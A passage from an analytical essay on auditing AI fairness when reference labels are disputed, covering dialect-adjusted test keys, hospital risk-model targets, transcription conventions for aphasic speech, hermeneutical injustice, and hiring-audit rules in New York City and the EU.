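The errors in the video task also depend on how the researchers decided which children had a disorder. They used a separate test, designed to avoid differences between dialects, and any mistakes in that test would affect the figures for all three keys. They chose the cutoffs using the same children they then evaluated, so the errors would probably be higher for new children.

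Giving credit for dialect forms does not always close the gap in scores. In *African American preschoolers performance on norm referenced language assessments*, researchers applied a modified scoring key to one part of a preschool language test. Scores rose, but children whose speech differed strongly from mainstream English still scored significantly lower than those whose speech differed little or not at all. This result alone does not show whether the remaining gap came from the rest of the test, the key or the children's language skills.

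*Examining the Utility of Scoring Modifications as a Culturally Responsive Approach* (Johnson, King-St. Remy and Smith, 2024) reviews three studies of these keys and advises clinicians not to rely on standardized tests alone. It recommends adding samples of the child's everyday speech and tests of how well the child learns something new. Pearson published the review, although its conclusion hardly favors the CELF, which Pearson sells. The South Carolina Department of Education's *Standardized Assessment Support Document* also warns schools that modified scoring can lead them to identify too few children or too many.

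### Priority for extra health care

A hospital that uses a model to rank patients, so that it can offer extra care to the sickest, also has to choose a reference. Here the reference is the target, the quantity the model should predict. One large American hospital used a commercial model that predicted each patient's health-care costs. Patients who scored in the top 3% automatically became candidates for a coordinated-care program.

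Costs, the poor proxy described earlier, understate Black patients' need for care. Obermeyer and colleagues examined this model in 2019 and attributed this to unequal access to care. They found that Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score. Racial bias was lower when they predicted either avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospitalizations, or the number of active chronic illnesses. The hospital could have defended its choice if costs had measured need equally well for everyone.

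In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when several targets are reasonable. They used data from the same hospital, in a partly synthetic version that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. For each of three targets (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic illnesses), they trained a model and selected the 3% of patients with the highest predictions.

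The team first measured the selected patients' share of each outcome, such as total health-care costs. In most comparisons, the models differed by less than 5 percentage points. But the share of Black patients among those selected differed by more than 10 points. Someone who judged the models only by their results on these outcomes would see little reason to prefer one, although the choice would considerably change who received care.

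A hospital does not have to choose a single target. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also combined the three predictions, after putting them on a common scale:

score = w₁ × total costs + w₂ × avoidable costs + w₃ × chronic illnesses

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The team searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients and found 0.05, 0 and 0.95. They describe the combined model as a "best of both worlds" solution because it also captured each outcome reasonably well. But 95% of the weight is on chronic illnesses, so it is nearly the same as the model that predicts illness alone. Most of the benefit in this example probably came from choosing a better target rather than from mixing several.

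The team uses the term "multi-target multiplicity" for differences in who gets selected that result from the choice or weighting of targets. They compared these with the differences that result from keeping the same target but changing the model slightly, with almost no loss of accuracy. With a single target, about 1% to 2% of the selected patients could lose their place because of such model changes. When the weights on the three targets could vary, nearly 5% could lose their place.

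The paper reports these percentages side by side, but the 2% for a single target is a share of the selected patients, while the 5% for several targets is a share of all patients. Suppose a program has 30 places for 1,000 patients. A small change to a single-target model could remove fewer than one of the 30 selected patients, while changing the weights on several targets could move almost 50 of the 1,000 patients into or out of the program. The choice of target would then matter far more than a comparison of 5% with 2% suggests.

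How much of this flexibility is legitimate depends on which targets are appropriate. One of the three is total cost, which Obermeyer and colleagues had shown understates Black patients' needs. It is sensible for planning a budget, but if the purpose is to find the sickest patients, an auditor has good reason to exclude it. Avoidable costs could have a milder form of the same problem. Without total cost, the differences in who gets selected might be smaller, so readers should not treat the gap of more than 10 points as a difference between three equally good measures of need.

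When the program had room for 10% of patients, more than half of the places went to the same patients however Watson-Daniels and colleagues weighted the three targets. The hospital could defend selecting these patients without first deciding which target was best.

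## Which labelings count as legitimate, and whether enforcing one is unjust

An auditor who allows several references has to decide which ones to accept. The set should be broad enough that reasonable practices don't count as errors, but not so broad that almost any output looks correct. Choi and colleagues propose three tests for choosing references and argue that enforcing a single convention is a form of injustice. Their tests leave out some practices that should probably be accepted, and their argument about injustice applies better to other kinds of label than to transcripts of speech by people with aphasia.

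### Three tests of legitimacy

According to Choi and colleagues, a legitimate convention meets three conditions:

- Recognition: a professional guideline, annotation manual or standard in the field sets it out. Their examples include CHAT, a format for transcribing clinical and child speech, and the standards of the National Court Reporters Association in the United States.
- Purpose: it has an identifiable use, which justifies what it keeps and what it leaves out.
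- Independence: nobody constructed it afterwards to raise or lower a particular system's score.

Verbatim transcripts for speech therapy and clean transcripts for general readers easily pass all three. A rule that deletes every third word serves no purpose, and a reference that reproduces a system's known mistakes is not independent.

The purpose test is harder to apply when a convention is useful for something other than the task being evaluated. Choi and colleagues scored interviews with people with aphasia against legal transcripts, although nobody recorded the interviews for a court. They reason that a convention is legitimate if professionals use it for something, whatever the recording. Including the legal reference affected their results slightly. For speakers with fluent aphasia, it was the most favourable reference for Rev's version 2 in verbatim mode, and without it these speakers'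 EID would fall from 12.14 points to 11.11. But the same reasoning would admit health-care costs as a reference for medical need, because hospitals use costs to plan budgets. An auditor can avoid this by accepting only conventions that suit the purpose the system is being tested for.

The independence test concerns motive, so a convention can pass it and still unintentionally favour a system. Rev's style guides pass because Rev wrote them for customers, even though Rev's systems have an advantage on references written by Rev's own transcribers.

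A rule can also pass all three tests and still be unfair. Meta's former rule on the word "shaheed" was a written policy with a clear purpose, and nobody designed it around a classifier's score. That made it a suitable reference for checking moderators' decisions, but it didn't necessarily make the policy fair.

Finally, the tests apply to different ways of writing down speech and cannot determine what somebody said. In a study by Love and Wright, eight trained forensic transcribers produced substantially different transcripts of the same audio. Choi and colleagues cite these as legitimate interpretations, not errors. That goes too far where the transcribers heard different words, because the speaker said only one of them. An auditor should treat such passages as uncertain instead of accepting every version as correct.

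### Practices that no manual records

The recognition test favours institutions because they write the manuals. Official isiXhosa spelling passes, but the mixed spelling in a Langa resident's "ndakhwaratina for fourteen days" does not. The way friends use a reclaimed slur among themselves also fails, because they don't publish guidelines for it.

Choi and colleagues admit that their reference set reflects conventions already in use, and that a fully just evaluation would add conventions developed by or with the communities concerned. They also note that the recognized conventions for a community's speech often come from researchers who study it, not from its members, and say that their framework does not resolve this problem.

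Dropping the recognition test altogether would let anyone call a personal preference a convention. A possible substitute is evidence of shared practice. If several members of a community, working separately, label new items the same way, they are probably following a convention, even if nobody has written it down.

This substitute would still exclude some of the practices that motivated it, because a real practice can vary too much to give each item one reference label. The Langa residents disagreed about most of the transcripts they saw, and the Black raters who judged posts containing the n-word agreed only slightly more often than chance.

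Another option is to write the manual with the community, as Tang and colleagues did for stuttered speech. Their guidelines would pass the recognition test if other professionals adopted them. But only eight people took part, and they cannot represent everyone who stutters.

### When an institution needs one rule

Some institutions have good reasons to enforce a single convention. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which labelers apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own opinions. A platform needs labels that follow its policy, while a researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs opinions.

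Röttger and colleagues object mainly to datasets that do neither. If labelers receive vague instructions, their labels do not apply any one rule consistently, and they do not provide a clear survey of opinion either. The team illustrated this by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20, each of which labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The table shows how often members of each group agreed, together with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labelers:

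| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People who received only a short definition of hate speech agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions. A dataset may therefore not reflect a single standard, even if its creators gave labelers a brief definition and believe that it does. High agreement shows that labelers can apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good one.

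Consistency matters a great deal in some settings. The two sides in a court case need to argue over the same record. A clinic that compares a patient's speech in March and June has to transcribe both recordings the same way, and a platform should treat similar posts alike. Röttger and colleagues add that a written rule creates accountability, because people can read and challenge it. A majority vote doesn't come with stated reasons that people can dispute.

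Such an institution can also reasonably test software against its own rule. A court that needs legal transcripts should find out how well a system produces them and for which speakers it does poorly. But the result would not show how accurately the system recognizes those speakers' words in general.

At a minimum, the institution should say which convention it used. In a later abstract, Choi and colleagues note that reporting "WER under non-verbatim convention" instead of just "WER" takes no extra effort. Their claim that it "changes everything" is an exaggeration. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, are more cautious about a different kind of audit, which tests whether an AI system's symbols have meaning. They argue that declaring a standard lets others inspect how the results depend on it and compare alternatives, but does not justify the standard.

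People whose practice differs from the rule are owed an explanation as well as a labeled score. For example, someone whose post a platform removes needs to know which part of the policy it broke. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotation usually loses the connection between an item and the guideline that determined its label, and proposes recording the guideline along with the label for every item.

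Users also need a way to complain. In the lecture *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that citizens are not free unless they get a fair hearing when they contest wrongful treatment. She applies this to police, juries and complaints panels. Users depend on a platform's complaints process in a similar way, although a platform is not a public institution of this kind.

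Ideally, people would have a say before the rule takes effect. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one rule can disregard minority views if marginalized people take no part in the choice. Christman (2012) adds in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"* that social rules need the support of the people who live under them, and that a remedy an institution simply imposes may be ineffective or even illegitimate.

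An institution should also check whether a less burdensome rule would achieve the same purpose. Munir and colleagues contrast justice as consistent procedure with justice as removing actual wrongs, and argue that data annotation favours procedure. Meta's rule on "shaheed" was procedurally consistent, but Meta's own later assessment supported a narrower rule. The need for a single policy therefore did not justify that particular one.

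### The argument for injustice

Choi and colleagues go beyond these duties and argue that enforcing one convention wrongs people as speakers and knowers. They rely on Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make an important experience understood because society lacks the concepts for it.

Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, gives the example of Carmita Wood, an American whose experience at work in the late 1960s had no name. Wood found it upsetting and demeaning but could not fully explain it, even to herself, until she and other women came up with the term "sexual harassment".

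Fricker's account requires a gap in the shared stock of concepts, and the gap must result from a group's unfairly small part in shaping that stock. Nobody in particular has to be at fault, and the gap doesn't have to affect everyone equally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* compares the gap to a public health service's lack of dental coverage, which applies to everyone but harms only people who cannot afford a dentist.

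Three other philosophers extend the idea in ways that matter for labels:

- Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, describes cases in which a group has the concepts it needs but outsiders have not taken them up. Black migrants to Britain after the Second World War saw themselves as citizens claiming their rights, while many white Britons thought only in terms of accepting or rejecting them.
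- Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, describes "willful hermeneutical ignorance", in which members of dominant groups refuse to acknowledge concepts that developed from marginalized people's experience.
- Elizabeth Anderson looks for causes in institutions. People who mostly deal with each other come to see the world alike, so a segregated institution can misunderstand outsiders even if none of its members is prejudiced. As Goetze recounts, Anderson compares relying on individual virtue to relying on charity to end mass poverty, and recommends social integration instead.

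In outline, Choi and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Several legitimate conventions exist for transcribing the speech of people with aphasia.
2. Benchmarks enforce the clean convention as if it were the only correct one.
3. This adds more measured error for people with aphasia than for other speakers.
4. It does so because the clean convention cannot represent their disfluencies as meaningful, and marginalized speakers had little part in shaping it.
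5. Burdening people through interpretive resources that they had no fair chance to shape is hermeneutical injustice.

They conclude that enforcing the clean convention is hermeneutical injustice. They also call it willful ignorance, because verbatim conventions already exist and benchmarks still do not use them.

The claim about benchmarks needs qualification. One of Choi and colleagues' examples is LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook recordings. Professional-sounding read speech contains few fillers or false starts, so its verbatim and clean transcripts would be nearly identical. LibriSpeech is a poor test of systems for people with aphasia mainly because of the recordings chosen. Another example is Mozilla's Common Voice, which they praise elsewhere in the paper for involving communities and documenting its choices, so participation does not guarantee that a project will adopt a different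 convention.

### Whether a concept is missing

Verbatim transcription is a familiar concept. Rev sells it alongside clean transcription, and people who build speech recognition systems know what a filler is. Fricker distinguishes hermeneutical injustice, which involves a lack of shared concepts, from a failure to use concepts that people already have. For instance, British films about the Second World War left out Black soldiers, although audiences had the concepts to understand that those soldiers had fought. On this account, a benchmark designer who knows about verbatim transcripts and ignores them may be at fault, but not for hermeneutical injustice.

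A defender of the argument could reject Fricker's requirement that a concept be missing. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that accounts which always require this are too narrow. If Falbo is right, the availability of verbatim transcripts does not refute Choi and colleagues, but they would still have to explain why failing to use those transcripts is unjust.

Goetze's and Pohlhaus's ideas don't fit this case easily either. Both concern concepts that come from marginalized people, whereas clinicians and researchers developed the verbatim conventions for aphasia. Choi and colleagues refer to "clinical speech communities", which blurs the difference between the specialists and their patients. The charge of willful ignorance also requires evidence of refusal, but habit, cost or a lack of thought could explain equally well why benchmarks report only one WER.

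Dialect is a better example. A transcriber who changes "she be working" to "she's working" loses a meaning that speakers of African American English share. Meta's rule on "shaheed" likewise recognized only one of the word's meanings. In both cases, the enforced label replaces what someone meant with something else, which leaving out an "um" usually does not do.

### Whether a bad score wrongs the speaker

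A word error rate measures the system, not the speaker. Choi and colleagues write that an affected group gets "systematically lower credibility assessments", but nobody in their study assessed the speakers' credibility. Goetze holds that hermeneutical injustice occurs only when someone tries and fails to understand or communicate an experience. When an auditor scores an old recording against an unsuitable transcript, the immediate result is misleading information for buyers and developers.

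The best reply is that scores influence which systems companies build and buy. If developers tune their products to clean references, a patient whose therapist needs every repetition transcribed may end up with worse software. Choi and colleagues also cite interviews by Harrington and colleagues in which older Black adults described changing how they spoke so that a voice assistant would understand them. These are harms to speakers, but the interviews concern how well the assistants worked, and neither team traces such harms to a benchmark's choice of reference.

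The objection is much weaker when the label is a judgement about a person. A language test scores a child directly, and an answer key that ignores dialect can lead to a mistaken diagnosis for a child who says "he walk". A moderator who labels a post "hateful" accuses its author and may remove the post. In such cases, enforcing one reference label can wrong someone even if it has no effect on developers or buyers.

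A higher measured error could even help a group. Scoring Rev's verbatim systems against clean references widened the error gap for people with non-fluent aphasia. A wider gap might attract more money and attention, so the group's advocates might reasonably prefer it.

But the attention could go to the wrong problem. With Rev's version 2, a developer could halve that gap by switching the output from verbatim to non-verbatim. That would suit speakers who want clean text but not a therapist who needs the disfluencies, and the developer might mistake the smaller gap for better recognition.

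A low measured error can do more damage than a high one, because it gives nobody a reason to look further. EID cannot detect harm from a system that has learned to match the enforced reference. For example, radiologists' grades of knee X-rays understate Black patients' pain, but software that reproduced those grades perfectly would have an EID of zero in an audit that enforced them.

### Exclusion or mismatch

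ΔEID does not show who took part in making a convention. For Rev's legal-mode system, it was 7.5 points when the audit enforced verbatim references, which are supposed to suit people with aphasia, and it was higher for the non-verbatim systems. If a positive ΔEID proved exclusion, the verbatim convention would exclude these speakers too. The simpler explanation is that any mismatch between system and reference penalizes disfluent speakers more.

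The reversed result for the legal-mode system raises the same difficulty. Few people would conclude from a negative ΔEID that the audit was unjust to fluent speakers. On Fricker's account, a gap in shared concepts wrongs a group only if it is unfair to that group, and fluent speakers have not been excluded from deciding how to transcribe speech. The unfairness has to come from the history of the convention, which ΔEID does not measure.

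Choi and colleagues partly accept this. They write that when a system matches the enforced convention, ΔEID approaches zero but the injustice remains, because it lies in the choice of convention. But if there can be injustice when ΔEID is zero, ΔEID does not measure the amount of injustice.

These objections don't rule out a more modest use of ΔEID. Choi and colleagues compare ΔEID to disparate impact, in which a practice that applies to everyone burdens one group more than another. Disparate impact is a reason to demand a justification for the practice, and there may be a good one. Similarly, a large positive ΔEID gives an auditor reason to ask who wrote the convention, whom they consulted, and whether another convention would serve the purpose as well.

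Institutions will differ on which labelings are legitimate and whether enforcing one is unjust. Choi and colleagues call the burden avoidable because EID would be zero if an audit scored each output against whichever legitimate reference suited it best. A general leaderboard could do that, but it would need extra transcripts. A clinic that needs to count a patient's repetitions cannot accept a transcript that omits them, so it cannot avoid the burden in practice.

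The argument is most defensible when it follows Anderson's emphasis on institutions. It then requires only that the people who set a standard rarely meet the people it burdens, and doesn't depend on a missing concept or a deliberate refusal. An auditor could investigate whether this is true of a given benchmark by examining its staff and procedures.

### Groups and practices

Both EID and the hermeneutical gap assign speakers to groups by a characteristic such as a diagnosis, and the hermeneutical gap also assigns each group one preferred convention. But people with the same diagnosis may have different preferences, which may also differ from their clinicians'. Medina similarly argues in *Hermeneutical injustice and polyphonic contextualism* (2012) that society contains several communities with their own ways of interpreting things, and that treating a gap in understanding as uniform misrepresents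 it.

Goetze suggests defining a group as only the members who agree. An auditor could do this by asking speakers how they want their words to appear and grouping them by their answers. But groups that are already small, such as Choi and colleagues' speakers with non-fluent aphasia, would become too small for a reliable comparison.

Grouping by diagnosis still makes sense for some questions. If a clean reference adds errors for people who repeat words, it does so whether or not they want the repetitions in the transcript. An auditor can therefore report the extra error for people with aphasia without assuming that they share a preference. To claim that the reference also ignores the group's own norms, the auditor needs evidence about what the group's members want.

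Some communities may not want outsiders to record their norms. Fricker points out that an oppressed group can benefit from keeping its ways of understanding to itself, because it needs a safe place to develop them or because sharing them would be pointless or dangerous. She cites the writer Alice Walker, whose parents in the segregated American South taught their children to see white people as "very stunted" and to treat their behavior like the weather. A written guide to how a community uses a reclaimed slur could help moderators leave its members' posts alone, but it could also help abusers disguise their own posts. Before adding such a practice to the reference set, an auditor should ask the people who use it whether they want it included.

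## What a fairness audit can still conclude

A fairness audit can still support some conclusions when the reference labels are disputed. Some fairness criteria don't use reference labels, and some gaps favor the same group whichever legitimate reference the auditor chooses. An auditor can find out which conclusions depend on that choice by scoring the system against several references.

### Which criteria use reference labels

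Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, sort the common criteria by what has to be equal between groups. Only the first two criteria in this table can be checked without reference labels:

| Criterion | What the auditor compares between groups | Uses reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (or demographic parity) | Share of "yes" answers | No |
| Selection-rate ratio | Share of "yes" answers, one divided by the other | No |
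| Equalized odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Share of "yes" answers that are correct | Yes |
| Error-rate gap | Average error, such as WER | Yes |

Choi and colleagues list demographic parity among the criteria that assume a fixed ground truth, but elsewhere they correctly note that it does not use the label.

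Ruf and Detyniecki advise auditors without reliable labels to use a criterion that doesn't need them. An auditor of a hiring tool or a content filter can do this by comparing the share of "yes" answers across groups. Speech recognition produces transcripts rather than yes-or-no answers, so an auditor needs some kind of reference.

### What an audit misses without labels

Ruf and Detyniecki's own example shows the main drawback of giving up labels. A fictional insurer uses a model to flag claims that may be fraudulent:

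| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All claims flagged | 12 of 36 (33%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 3 of 12 (25%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Honest claims flagged | 9 of 24 (38%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

The model satisfies statistical parity exactly, but it wrongly flags honest men more than twice as often as honest women and misses most of the fraud by men. An auditor who looked only at the first row would not see either problem.

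An accurate system can also fail statistical parity. About 99% of breast cancer occurs in women, so a good diagnostic tool should give many more women than men a positive result. To decide whether two groups should get positive results equally often, an auditor needs some idea of how common the condition is in each, and estimating this usually requires labels.

Disagreement over labels can therefore lead to disagreement over these underlying rates. In the earlier example of 100 posts from one community, the majority vote labeled 60 offensive and the community's own raters labeled 30. If both would label 30% of another group's posts offensive, the community's raters would find equal flagging rates reasonable, but the majority would find them too lenient on that community.

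Labels also influence a system through its training. The hospital model described earlier learned to predict health-care costs, which affected how many Black patients it selected. An auditor could measure the selection rates without labels, but couldn't tell from those rates alone that the choice of target was part of the cause.

An audit can also compare two sets of labels without treating either as correct. In *Differential Parity*, Yu, Xi and Shetty (2026) propose subtracting one set of decisions from the other and checking whether the difference is related to group membership. In their example, one recruiter rates women one point higher than a colleague does and men two points lower. The first recruiter therefore favors women by three points relative to the colleague, but this does not show which of them is fairer.

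An auditor could apply the same test to reference labels before evaluating any system. The majority labels 30 more of the community's 100 posts "offensive" than the community does. If the two sets of raters agree about the second group's posts, the majority's labels are harsher than the community's only on the first group, by 30 percentage points.

Comparing averages can miss disagreements that cancel out. For example, two guidelines might differ on twenty posts, with ten offensive only under the first and ten only under the second. The share of offensive posts would be the same under both, but a filter could make quite different errors under each.

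### How to compute the range of a gap

If several references are legitimate, an auditor can compute the gap separately for each one. For groups A and B and a reference convention p,

gap(p) = WER of group A against p − WER of group B against p

The range of the gap runs from the smallest of these values to the largest. These are the figures from the aphasia study for version 2 of Rev's system in verbatim mode:

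| Reference | Control speakers | Speakers with non-fluent aphasia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 4.03% | 17.53% | 13.50 points |
| Legal | 5.71% | 19.60% | 13.89 points |
| Clean | 8.76% | 30.44% | 21.68 points |

The gap ranges from 13.50 to 21.68 points. Someone who knew only each group's lowest and highest WER might get a different answer. Subtracting opposite ends of the two groups' ranges gives

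17.53 − 8.76 = 8.77 points

30.44 − 4.03 = 26.41 points

The range from 8.77 to 26.41 is more than twice as wide because each end compares groups scored by different rules. At the low end, speakers with aphasia are scored against verbatim transcripts and control speakers against clean ones. At the high end, the transcript types are swapped.

Suppose everyone in two groups says "I um I want the the blue cup", and a system transcribes every word correctly. Both groups have a WER of 0% against verbatim references and 60% against clean ones, so the gap between them is zero under either convention. Subtracting opposite ends of the two groups' WER ranges would give a misleading range of −60 to 60 points for the gap.

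An auditor who wants to know whether a system works worse for one group than another should use the same reference convention for both. Readers also need the convention stated next to each group's error rate, because they cannot work out the correct range from two unlabeled intervals.

### When groups could have different references

Different references make sense when people need different things from the system. A clinic might want a patient's words verbatim and the therapist's questions tidied up. It could score the system's output for each speaker against the kind of transcript it wants for that speaker. The scores would show how well the system meets the clinic's needs, but not whose words it recognizes better.

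A single well-chosen rule is enough for some cases that seem to require different references. For example, the rule "keep the speaker's own grammar" produces "she be working" for one speaker and "she's working" for another.

In the children's language tests, researchers had a better reason to use a separate cutoff for each dialect, because an independent diagnosis let them check whether each cutoff identified the right children. Auditors of transcripts rarely have such a check.

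Using each group's supposed norms can also make a system look misleadingly fair. Choi and colleagues associate verbatim clinical transcripts with speakers who have aphasia. If an auditor used those transcripts for speakers with aphasia and clean transcripts for everyone else, the gap for Rev's verbatim system would be 8.77 points, smaller than under any shared reference. It would be smaller only because the system's verbatim output doesn't match the clean references, which raises the control speakers' WER.

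Scoring each group against its most favourable reference is safer. If the auditor picks one reference per group from the same list, the resulting gap always falls within the shared-reference range. To see why, let a be the most favourable reference for group A and b the one for group B:

- Moving group B from b to a can only raise its WER, which narrows the gap or leaves it unchanged. The gap on the most favourable references is therefore at least gap(a).
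- Moving group A from a to b can only raise its WER, which widens the gap or leaves it unchanged. The gap on the most favourable references is therefore at most gap(b).

For example, Rev's version 2 in verbatim mode had its lowest WER for speakers with fluent aphasia (13.92%) on the legal references and its lowest for control speakers (4.03%) on the verbatim references. The difference of 9.89 points lies between the gaps between the two groups on the legal references (8.21) and the verbatim references (10.92).

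### Gaps that keep the same direction

An auditor's firmest possible conclusion is that one group has more errors under every legitimate reference. Choi and colleagues' results support this conclusion for speakers with non-fluent aphasia. They report group results for all 15 combinations of five Rev configurations and three references, and every gap is positive, from 10.72 to 23.60 points. The paper also gives error rates for speakers with fluent aphasia in 11 of these combinations, and those gaps are all positive too, from 8.21 to 17.30 points.

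A developer could not blame these gaps on the auditor's choice among the three conventions. But the results do not identify the cause. The systems may have had too little training on such speech, or the speech may be harder to recognize even for a well-trained system.

The 15 gaps are also weaker evidence than 15 separate studies would be. They all come from the same 12 speakers with non-fluent aphasia and 29 control speakers, so an unusual sample would affect all of them. One company's transcribers wrote all the references, so a convention from elsewhere might give a different result.

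For yes-or-no labels, an auditor can sometimes rule out a reversal without scoring the system again. If the gap between two groups' overall error rates is larger than the sum of their shares of disputed labels, the same group has the higher error rate whichever reference label is used.

### Gaps whose size depends on the reference

The size of a gap may be uncertain even when its direction is certain. If a buyer rejected any system with a gap of more than 15 points, Rev's version 2 in verbatim mode would pass on the verbatim and legal references but fail on the clean ones. The auditor would have to ask which kind of transcript the buyer needs, or report that the result depends on the transcription convention.

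If the buyer's limit were 10 points, all five configurations would fail on all three references. The exact size of the gap would still be uncertain, but the decision would not depend on it.

### Rankings that reverse

The choice of reference matters most when an auditor tries to say which system is fairer. These are the gaps between speakers with non-fluent aphasia and control speakers for the two modes of Rev's version 2:

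| Reference | Verbatim mode | Non-verbatim mode | Mode with the smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 13.50 | 19.84 | Verbatim |
| Clean | 21.68 | 10.72 | Non-verbatim |
| Legal | 13.89 | 11.27 | Non-verbatim |

Neither mode is fairer in general. A therapist who needs every repetition has reason to choose the verbatim mode, and someone who wants readable captions has reason to choose the other.

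The five configurations in this study form ten pairs, and in eight of them, which configuration has the smaller gap depends on the reference. Some of these reversals are too small to take seriously. For example, version 3 in verbatim mode has a smaller gap than version 2 only on the clean references, and only by 0.93 points.

The ranking does not reverse for the other two pairs. On all three references, version 2 in non-verbatim mode has a smaller gap than version 3 in either non-verbatim or legal mode. Choi and colleagues' claim that which system appears fairer "depends entirely" on the convention is too strong for these pairs. An auditor could recommend version 2 in non-verbatim mode over those two alternatives without settling which reference is best, though only cautiously, because the sample is small.

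The more accurate system can also be the less fair one under a single reference. On the legal references, the verbatim mode of version 2 has the lower overall WER, 10.46% against 11.46%, but the larger gap. Agreeing on a reference would not remove this trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

### When the right target is in doubt

The reference labels may also be different prediction targets, such as a patient's health-care costs and number of chronic illnesses. Watson-Daniels and colleagues say an auditor could compute a false positive rate for each target. But they see no clear way to weigh a high rate for one target against a low rate for another when the correct target is in doubt.

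Suppose a hospital's model has a false positive rate for Black patients that is 10 points higher than for white patients when the target is serious illness, and 4 points lower when it is high costs. If costs get a share w of the weight and illness gets the rest, the combined gap is

10 × (1 − w) − 4 × w = 10 − 14w

The gap is positive if costs get less than about 71% of the weight and negative if they get more. The auditor cannot determine from the data which weight to use.

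Even with agreed weights, the two rates describe different people, since one is a share of patients without serious illness and the other is a share of patients without high costs. A difference of one percentage point may therefore represent a different number of patients in each rate, and the consequences for those patients may also differ.

If the gap between groups has the same direction for every target, the combined gap has that direction too, whatever the weights. If the directions differ, the auditor should first drop any target that does not suit the purpose, such as costs when the goal is to find the sickest patients. If several targets remain, reporting the error rates for each one separately is better than combining them with weights nobody has justified.

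Watson-Daniels and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest number of people from a group that a program could select by changing the weights on its targets. This range shows how much the choice of weights affects the group's access to the program, and calculating it does not require comparing error rates across targets. Like other measures that don't use labels, it does not show whether the program selects the people who most need help.

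Watson-Daniels and colleagues also look for "stable points", people who get the same decision from every acceptable model. They suggest that the hospital may need to think harder about which model to use, or whether to use one at all, if few of the selected patients are stable points.

### What New York City and the European Union require

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out the audit requirements in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) and lists July 5, 2023, as the rule's effective date in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

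If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into categories, the auditor must calculate each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor must calculate each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for all candidates. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get an "impact ratio". The auditor must do this for groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

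In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 42.0% of Black men and 52.2% of white men, the group with the highest rate. The impact ratio for Black men is about 0.81. The rule requires employers to publish such ratios but sets no minimum.

These calculations do not use reference labels, and the rule does not require error rates. In another of its examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The auditor compares how often men and women score above the median, but does not have to check whether the scores are accurate or what "culture fit" means. A tool could therefore have an impact ratio of 1 for every group and still choose the wrong people from some of them.

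The rule requires employers to publish the "source and explanation of the data" and, if the auditor used test data instead of records from actual use, to explain how the test data was produced. Employers could also describe how the data was labeled, but the rule does not require them to disclose a labeling convention.

The rule also excludes tools that only transcribe interviews. If an employer uses one tool to transcribe interviews and another to score them, the audit covers only the scoring tool. Transcription errors might lower one group's scores, but the audit would not show that they were the cause.

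Lawyers expect the department to become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes increased funding and staff for enforcement and recommends that companies list their automated hiring tools.

The EU AI Act sets data and accuracy requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many hiring tools. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed these requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027.

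In the version adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the Act requires developers to manage their data properly, including how they label it and what they assume it measures. They must also describe their labeling procedures in technical documentation for the authorities. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the measure used, but does not expressly require developers to name the labeling convention behind the figure. The developer of a high-risk system that transcribes speech could therefore report its WER without telling customers whether the reference transcripts were verbatim or clean.

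The 2026 amendment mainly changes deadlines and the powers of supervisory authorities, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, as the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That may help auditors find out which group each person belongs to, which they need to know to compare groups, with or without reference labels.

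## Scoring against several written references

An auditor can state which transcription convention an error rate is based on, even where no law requires it. With several transcripts of each recording, the auditor can also report a score for every convention, accept whichever transcript the output matches best, or count errors only where the transcripts agree. Alternatively, the auditor can choose the convention that suits the system's purpose and tell the system to follow it. These methods measure different things, and some can hide a problem that affects one group more than another.

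### Naming the convention

The easiest change is to write "9.81% WER (verbatim)" instead of "9.81% WER". Choi and colleagues want leaderboards, dataset documentation and descriptions of commercial systems to include such labels. Toyin and colleagues ask researchers who work on atypical speech to do something similar. They found only one recent paper from the main speech conferences that evaluated systems on both verbatim and intended transcripts.

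Buyers can tell from a label that a score does not fit their purpose, but they still don't have the score they need. A one-word label can also be too vague. For example, neither "verbatim" nor "clean" describes TED-LIUM's transcripts well. A more useful label would link to the transcribers' instructions and to the script that cleans the text before scoring.

### A score for every convention

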